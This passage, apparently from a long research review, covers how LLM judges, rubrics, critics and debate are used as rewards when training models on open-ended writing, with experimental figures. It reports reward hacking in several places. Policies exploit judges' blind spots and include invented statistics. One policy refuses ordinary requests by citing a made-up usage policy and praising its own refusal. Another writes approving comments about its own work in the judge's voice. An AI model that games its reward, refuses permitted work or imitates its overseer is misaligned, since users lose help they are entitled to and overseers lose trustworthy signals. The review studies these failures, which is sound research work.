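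Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. If one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
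| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge newly credited was missing from the answers, according to the panel. This share can rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge, because mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. That probably explains some of the rise, since the panel's own scores had levelled off by the middle of the run.

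With the weak judge, the policy also lost some of its real progress. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Exploitation of the weak judge increased about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

Under the rubric for the two dentist letters, reply B beats reply A by 8 points to 7 if the judge misses B's false claim about tooth loss. A judge that catches most invented statistics still rewards the ones it misses, so those will turn up more often in later letters.

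### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit but the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups. The examples below illustrate these groups using the letter.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The letter has to suggest a check-up and explain why it matters, but only suggests one |
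| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The letter has to say that the friend isn't to blame, but only sounds friendly |
| Checking too loosely | 29.4% | The letter has to suggest a way to cope with the drill, but only mentions the drill |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. This suggests that the errors come from ordinary difficulties in marking prose against a list, and that a better judge has them less often. Narrower criteria might help with some of them. For example, a developer could split "suggests a check-up and explains why" into two criteria.

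### A signal for when to stop

Three leading models are too expensive for many developers to use as a panel at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measured how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

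gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with it

Both averages are per token. If they are −1.0 and −0.7, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward kept rising until the end, or very nearly, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The method works because the answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave these answers 0.75 to 0.83 out of 1, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

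Stopping at the right moment improved the panel's score only slightly. Across the three policy sizes, a developer who stopped when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with up to 1.81% for one who followed the training judge's reward. The gap also measures only how closely the policy meets the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong thing.

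### A better score and a worse answer

This was a serious problem even with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric in view, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the *untrained* one on 78.4%. The models also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
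|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this comes from what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. A longer answer can include more of the required facts but also more false ones.

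Overall quality fell less with the strong judge. The fall with the weak judge was more than twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science. But the strong judge could still reward a worse answer even when it applied the rubric correctly.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this reversal. The judges without the rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark down an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong", which comes close to describing the trained policy. The researchers also ran each training setup only once, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers. A patient might prefer the longer answer, though probably nobody would want its extra errors.

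### Which mistakes a policy finds

A judge can have a blind spot that training never reaches. The policy has to write something that falls into it before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that a developer can make before training:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

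Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them follow one worthless pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that pattern earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second worthless pattern, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but which appears in only 0.5% of answers, earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern, even though the judge is worse at spotting the second.

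The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty or nonsensical answers to mathematics problems, using judges that could see the correct answer. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

All 12 runs used hard problems. If a worthless answer is the only one of eight to earn a reward, group-relative training gives it an advantage of about 2.6, compared with only about 0.6 if the judge accepts six of the eight. This is a problem for open-ended training, where developers often want prompts that the policy still fails most of the time.

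A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns, which rarely appeared in ordinary answers.

These results also give some support to the optimists. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the worthless patterns first, because they found only 19 examples in 174,760 of its natural answers. Control runs without this teaching showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The policy also didn't exploit xVerify, a strict judge that accepted each pattern at most 0.4% of the time. This reassurance probably doesn't extend to invented statistics, which language models write without being taught.

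### Judges that think before they score

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it scores an answer, as many recent models do before they reply. This might help it notice problems that it would miss if it scored quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

The researchers treated gpt-oss-120B as the gold-standard judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then with a reward for matching its score. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges and used the gold judge to score the policies' answers.

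Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning hacked it. The training judge's score approached 9 while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with that judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy still hacked it.

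When a model trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Agreement measured beforehand wouldn't have predicted this, because a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (85.9 versus 87.8).

When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about good habits. It wrote that a usage policy prohibited the request, made up a policy to match, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and all of them followed this pattern. The gold judge gave these refusals high scores. The trick still worked after the judge's instructions were rewritten to warn against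 it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used test, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This result ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

The small judges had probably learned the gold judge's systematic errors along with its reasoning. When small judges had learned to reason without imitating the gold judge, the policies trained against them scored low with the gold judge, as did policies trained against judges without reasoning. Learning the gold judge's reasoning therefore made the small judges imitate it more closely, which is useful only as far as the gold judge is accurate. Running the reasoning judge also took as many processors as training the policy.

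This result raises doubt about any check that relies on other models, including the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, while the fake refusals rose sharply only after at least 700. Steps in the two projects aren't directly comparable, but a longer run gives a policy more chances to find an answer that all the judges wrongly reward.

### Many rules at once

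A judge may also apply the same rule differently depending on what else it has to check. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues studied this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. Six judges read 500 conversations and checked each reply against all the rules together, then against each rule in a separate call.

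In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the model said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57 rules. In another case described by Liao and colleagues, a model told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. Gpt-oss-120B, the strong judge in the medical experiments, flagged the reply for encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked only that rule, but judged it safe advice when it checked the whole list.

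Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its overall verdict differs from the strictest of its separate verdicts on the individual rules. With two rules, judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%. The judges combined their own rule-by-rule notes correctly, so the difference came from how they read each rule when it was part of a long list. Nearly all the significant changes were towards leniency.

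The overall figures may exaggerate the long list's problems. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its separate checks, it will raise at least one false alarm in 4% of good conversations with two independent checks, and in 68% with 57. Some of the inconsistency could therefore come from the separate checks being too strict. Without official verdicts to compare with, the experiment can't show which reading was right. It does show that putting a prohibition in a long list may make it weaker than the developer intended.

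Checking 16 answers against 57 rules separately takes 912 calls to the judge instead of 16. Asking for a verdict on each rule within one call reduced inconsistency for three of the judges but increased it for two others. The inconsistency may be smaller for rubrics that list specific facts. The medical judges in the Scale AI project marked all the criteria in one call, and marking them separately changed their agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

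### Training the judge as well

So far the judge has stayed fixed while the policy learned. Supporters of judge models can argue that developers should train the judge too, since judging is a skill. Liao and colleagues used group-relative training to reward a judge when its verdict on the full list matched its separate verdicts. Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations, but they didn't test whether the improved judge would train a better policy. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, 2026) tested this with judges of how natural a text sounds in 47 languages. Judges trained by reinforcement learning could serve as reward models and improve a policy's writing, though they still differed from human judges.

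Those methods need some source of correct verdicts. Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, tried to do without one. Their method, CoNL, has four copies of a model work on the same problem and trains writing and judging together. The procedure has four rounds:

1. Each copy writes an answer.
2. Each copy ranks the answers without seeing the others' rankings, and writes critiques.
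3. Each copy revises its answer or defends it against the critiques.
4. Each copy ranks the final answers.

A program uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn each set of rankings into scores. Critics earn a reward when the answers they criticised rise:

critic's reward = sum of (final score − first score), counting only the increases

In one example, a critic pointed out a counting error, the author corrected it, and the answer's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic received a reward of 0.28. Another critic attacked a correct proof and received no reward, because the proof's score fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The copies are also rewarded for highly ranked answers and for agreeing with the majority in the last round. They are not rewarded for the first rankings, because otherwise they could mark every draft down and then be rewarded when the scores recovered.

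The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. None of the rewards used the correct answers, but the training used problems from the tests.

| Training | DeepMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| Four copies, rewarded for matching the majority's answer | 78.8% | 70.2% |
| CoNL without the reward for critics | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| CoNL | 87.1% | 73.5% |

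The reward for critics also improved the judging. The correlation between the copies' rankings and the correctness of the DeepMath answers was 0.78 with the reward and 0.55 without it. After critique, the copies corrected 82.4% of wrong DeepMath answers and changed 3.1% of right ones to wrong ones. On the harder AIME problems, those rates were 41.2% and 9.4%.

The other copies can often check a mathematical critique, but they may not be able to check a comment on a letter. All four copies also have the same gaps in knowledge, as Kimi K2 did when it judged its own answers, so they may all accept reply B's statistic. A critic could earn a reward by recommending the statistic to the writer of reply A, as long as the others ranked the revised letter higher. The scores are also relative, so critics get little or nothing if all four letters improve equally.

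The version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference extends the tests to creative writing, health advice and research planning. Its summary reports that CoNL clearly beats other methods that don't use correct answers. CoNL is therefore a promising way to improve a judge, but what counts as an improvement still depends on the copies' own judgments.

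### How far a better judge can take the training

As critics say, a good score on a fixed test doesn't show how accurate a judge will stay during training. But the evidence doesn't establish their stronger prediction, that the policy will learn to exploit every remaining mistake. How soon a policy exploits a mistake seems to depend on how often it writes the kind of answer the judge gets wrong, and some mistakes may be too rare to be exploited in a short run. A better judge therefore lets a developer train for longer before the reward stops being a useful measure of quality, which is worth the extra expense.

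A judge model can't replace a check from outside the training. A panel of other models is a reasonable start, but it will miss any fault the models share, such as a bias toward machine-written prose. Liu and colleagues found the fake refusals by reading the answers, after two capable judges had given them high marks.

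## Can written criteria capture what makes writing good?

A judge that applies every criterion correctly will still reward poor writing if the criteria leave out what makes writing good. Supporters of rubrics tend to think they can fix this by adding the missing criteria, and they expect 30 criteria to describe a good letter better than four. Sceptics reply that experienced readers recognise good writing by features nobody has written down. They also expect any fixed list to stop being useful for training, because a policy soon meets the criteria it can meet and then learns nothing more from them.

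One answer to the first objection is to leave the criteria unwritten. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* argues that a judge that reasons before scoring can apply criteria flexibly without explicit scoring rules. This approach works only if the judge can already recognise good writing.

### When the judge prefers the machine

Researchers at Meta tested whether judges can do this, first in a September 2026 blog post and then more fully in *Aligning Autoresearch* that October. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model then chose between the two versions twice, once in each order. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Depending on the pairing, the judges preferred the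 model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

Written criteria made this worse. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 devise a standard method for writing each section's rubric, the model's version of the section scored higher than the human author's every time. The first rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A human author leaves most of these out of a conclusion because the reader has just seen them, but the models included them and ended up summarizing the whole paper. More criteria of this kind would only have increased the reward for doing so.

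The comparison assumes that the originals were better, but some academic prose is bad. The researchers chose the best-written papers using ratings from Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's own model, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the replacement. The assumption is safer for the project's two other kinds of writing, because the test stories came from novels by Nobel and early Pulitzer winners and the encyclopedia sections from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly.

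### Learning criteria from experts

Meta's remedy, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), assumes that the expert's text should win and searches for criteria under which it does.

1. The researchers take a passage by an expert and have a model write the same passage from the same context.
2. Following general instructions, a model reads the context and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. A judge scores both passages from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
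3. A program calculates the gap, which is the experts' average score minus the model's.
4. Another model, Kimi K2.6, reads the instructions, the gap and the judge's reasons, starting with the worst failures. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. Steps 2 to 4 repeat several times, and the researchers keep the best version.
5. The policy trains with the resulting rubrics as its reward.
6. The search starts again with the improved policy, and the cycle continues until the search finds no gap.

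The instructions have a length limit, so Kimi has to merge criteria rather than keep adding them. In a first trial with 13 papers, the gap on the five papers kept out of the search rose from −4.2 to +2.76.

The best instructions from this trial gave 35% to 40% of the marks for keeping to the section's purpose. They treated leaving things out as a sign of judgement and penalised details that belonged elsewhere. An introduction, for example, could explain what earlier research had missed but not how the authors trained their model. This is mostly good advice, and it is evidence against the sceptics, because a search through examples produced a written criterion that the first rubrics lacked. Other rules are more doubtful, such as the ban on exact results in abstracts, except for broad gains, since many researchers read abstracts to find those numbers.

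### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They then tested it with GPT-5.6 as the judge, on a scale where the human originals score 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

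*Aligning Autoresearch* attributes the weak result on Wikipedia partly to the training judge. Even with the learned criteria, Qwen3.5-27B as judge scored another model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones. Good criteria are therefore not enough if the judge can't recognise the qualities they describe.

For papers, the researchers learned three sets of rubrics, trained on the first two, and reported each model's lowest score across the three. Scores during training support the claim that a fixed list of criteria becomes less useful as training continues. After training on the first set, the policy scored 11.0 on that set, higher than the human authors, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Further training brought the second score back to 10.4.

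The second set wasn't a good general description of quality either. Eight of the ten models tested scored higher on it than the human authors did. The set came from a search for faults in one model, and most of the other models apparently didn't share those faults.

The rubrics also missed features that a program could have counted. In stories, the policy's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and its passages had about half as many paragraphs as the originals. The researchers then multiplied the rubric reward by a score for how closely 12 such features matched the original. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

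There is little evidence from human readers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's for 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", and points out that the claim rests on these 38 judgements.

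Results this one-sided are very unlikely to be luck. The bigger problem is that the researchers judged their own method, and compared the trained model only with the one they started from. The comparisons are good evidence that training improved the model. But the claim that the trained model writes papers better than Claude 5.5 Opus, or nearly as well as the human authors, depends on GPT-5.6 and the learned rubrics.

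### Quality or authorship?

A search for criteria that separate human writing from model writing may find signs of a human author instead of signs of quality. Leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). If people make more typing errors than models do, for example, a criterion that rewarded a few errors would widen the score gap between human and model texts, and a policy trained on it would learn to make typing errors.

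Meta's researchers told Kimi to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". But the instructions Kimi wrote require the rubric to separate excellent human writing from "competent model completions", which a judge could do by recognizing whether a human or a model wrote the text.

To check whether the criteria only detect human authorship, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of different quality. The human papers scored higher by 1.39 points in the best-written group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. If the criteria only detected human authorship, the three gaps should have been about the same, so much of the score probably reflects quality.

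There are still two reasons for doubt. First, the quality ratings seem to have come from Muse Spark 1.1. If so, the result shows only that the criteria match that model's ratings. Second, even the worst human papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's writing. Either GPT-5.6 writes worse than a poor academic writer, or part of the score rewards human authorship rather than quality.

In theory, repeating the cycle would solve this. If no criterion could separate the policy's writing from the experts', the policy would be writing as well as they do. But with only one or two rounds of training, the policy may fix the differences that are easiest to fix, which may not be the ones readers care about.

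The method also needs a large supply of expert writing. Prize-winning novels are easy to find, but there are probably few public collections of excellent writing for more specific tasks, such as a letter to a friend who avoids the dentist.

### Criteria that change during training

Ordinary rubrics also become less useful as training continues. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising, but the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at about 55% to 65%.

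They then added one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The judge now also compared stories in pairs, so the gradual schedule may explain only part of these results.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds new criteria while the policy trains. The policy writes eight video scripts for each request, and a judge scores them against a rubric. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects group-relative training. GPT-5.4 therefore compares the scripts and replaces up to three such criteria with new ones about differences it finds, leaving the rest unchanged. The judge then rescores the same eight scripts before the policy updates.

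In one case, all eight ghost story scripts included everything requested. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks because its ending explained them. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared new criteria that reward strengths with new ones that penalise flaws. GPT-5.4 scored the trained policies out of 100 on 12 fixed qualities.

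| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 |
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| New criteria for strengths | 73.96 |
| New criteria for both | 74.63 |
| New criteria for flaws | 75.80 |

Listing pitfalls in the rubrics did not help Gunjal and colleagues' medical models, perhaps because the rubric writers had to predict the mistakes, whereas GPT-5.4 could read the scripts first.

GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the test, which may have helped the method. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the method's scripts to those produced by training on fixed rubrics, and so did human raters, by 38 pairs to 13 with nine undecided. The benefit for writing in general looks smaller, since the WritingBench score rose only from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10. Revising rubrics also doesn't help by itself, as two other methods that did so performed slightly worse than the fixed rubrics they started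 from.

### Splitting criteria that are too broad

A developer can also improve the list before training begins. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start with eight sample answers to a prompt and have a model draft criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the dentist letter, "is supportive" might become "offers to come along" and "mentions the fear of the drill".

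The model then removes near-duplicates. It also discards any criterion that favours answers from Llama3-8B, a small model, over answers from the much stronger GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average number of criteria has grown from 7.4 to about 20. Finally, a program adjusts the weights so that criteria that usually go together, such as "warm" and "friendly", don't count twice.

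The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the better of two answers. JudgeBench's pairs each have a known right choice and are mostly about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The last column uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Criteria | JudgeBench | People's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Drafted from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Drafted with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
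| Split and filtered | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% |

As in Meta's test, the judge did worse with a list drafted from the prompt alone than with no list. On JudgeBench, most of the improvement over that list came from letting the model see sample answers. On people's votes, which are closer to a test of taste, the judge still did slightly worse with sample answers alone than with no criteria, and it needed the splitting and filtering to do better.

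Policies trained on these rubrics also beat those trained with the other methods on a general test and a medical one, though both tests are themselves graded with rubrics.

The filter is the weak point for writing. It treats GPT-4o's answers as better than Llama's, so it could throw out a criterion for plain language if the smaller model wrote more plainly. Shen and colleagues in effect use a strong model as the standard of quality, and Meta's results suggest that this is a poor standard for prose.

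### Checking only the likeliest failure

Twenty criteria take more work to check than seven, but *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by checking the criterion an answer is most likely to fail. If a good answer has to meet every criterion, one failure is enough to reject it.

They tested this mainly on short biographies and computer programs. For biographies, a critic model reads the writer model's text and names a claim that is probably wrong, and a separate checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0; if it is right, the scores are reversed. Both models train on these scores. The table covers eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

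| Training | Share of facts that were correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | None |
| Reward model | 0.723 | None |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 439,000 |
| Checking the critic's choice | 0.889 | 77,000 |

Accuracy is only slightly higher than when everything is checked, but much less checking is needed. However, the critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a test with a smaller model, the writer model got past the critic by including less information. Its biographies had 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept training. Accuracy was slightly higher with the frozen critic, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this drop.

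Unlike a critic in a debate, this critic earns nothing for inventing a flaw, as long as the checker is reliable. With reply B, it would probably point to the claim about tooth loss, dental statistics would show that it is false, and the letter would get no reward. But no reference work can settle whether a letter's sympathy sounds forced. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they haven't tested it on them.

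### When the editors disagree

Expert readers are presumably the final authority on qualities like these, and they often disagree. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism and linguistics what makes text "slop", and turned their answers into a list of faults. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search questions.

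The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can be low because one label is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

The editors agreed much better on where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so marking a lot of text raises it. On the second measure of agreement, the editors scored 0.75 for whether a text had factual errors, but only 0.24 for problems of tone and 0.15 for structure.

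The editors could often find the same weak passages but disagreed about what was wrong with them and whether they spoiled the text. A longer list of criteria can help with finding faults but not with deciding how much each fault should count, because that differs between readers. For creative writing, Ye and Benton's rounds of expert feedback keep the reward up to date, but the developer still has to choose which experts to follow.

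Averaging the experts' scores can produce writing that none of them likes best. Suppose one editor gives brevity three quarters of the weight and warmth one quarter, and another does the reverse. Both editors read reply A, reply B with the false claim removed, and a new reply C that falls between A and B.

| Reply | Brevity | Warmth | First editor | Second editor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
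| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B, corrected | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

C has the highest average, so training would reinforce it most, even though no editor likes it best. This may be partly why machine prose so often seems competent and bland. C could be a sensible letter to send to a stranger, but this writer knows the reader. A developer could keep brevity and warmth as criteria and set their weights for each reader, which here means finding out what the friend likes.

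## Does winning a debate mean being right?

In a debate, the critic earns its reward by changing the judge's verdict, whether or not its objection is true. Supporters of debate expect true objections to be the easiest to defend, so training a critic to win should make it better at exposing errors. Sceptics expect the critic to learn which bluffs and quibbles sway its particular judge. Most of the debates described earlier can't show who is right, because the debaters had never been trained to win.

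### Training debaters on short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate two-choice questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and a program played both debates out to the end. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had first trained on human verdicts, because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

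The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. After consultants were trained, the judge sided with them more often, but its accuracy didn't improve.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Trained consultants repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches was already in their first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked on the training judge but not on GPT-4o.

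However, letting the debaters answer each other hardly improved the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 68% of the time with a single consultant. Most of the gain over a single consultant therefore came from reading a case for both answers. The experiment also couldn't show whether a model that writes its own answers would learn to write better ones, because one side always had the right answer.

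### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to play both the proposer and the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

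For each problem, a program picked one turn of the debate at random and had the policy write several versions of it, keeping any earlier turn fixed. The judge then cast eight votes on each version, each for either the proposer or the critic. About half of each batch therefore trained the policy to solve problems and half to criticise solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results, except in a separate run that rewarded the policy directly for correct answers.

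They also needed a measure of the judge that would fall if it accepted too many wrong answers or rejected too many right ones. They chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The table shows three invented judges, each marking 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

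| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The judge that the proposer has fooled still gets 72% of its verdicts correct, but only because most of the answers are right. Its low MCC shows that it can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

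When the policy trained against the judge alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was higher.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how well the policy could have done with a perfect judge. Before rounding, the share of the gap that debate closed was:

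gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less reliable than the accuracies it is calculated from, because it divides one small difference by another and relies on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been 37%. The comparison between debate and the judge alone is based on more runs, four of debate and three of the judge alone. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this overstates the certainty because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

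### Staying at the peak

After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone, but with debate it stayed near its highest level for many more training steps. This difference matters more than the two extra points.

The researchers could find each peak because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to give advice sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the advice has started to get worse. With a method that holds its peak, the developer can stop late without losing much. If training against the judge alone peaked at 72.6% but slipped to 65% by the time the developer stopped, and debate held its peak, debate's advantage would be nearly ten points instead of two.

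Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the proposer. Both changes gave the policy less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, so the policy seems to have had enough training to finish improving. A run with the judge alone at the lower rate would help show how much of the stability comes from slower learning rather than from debate.

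The answers also suggest that the critic made a difference. In the runs without one, the policy learned to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

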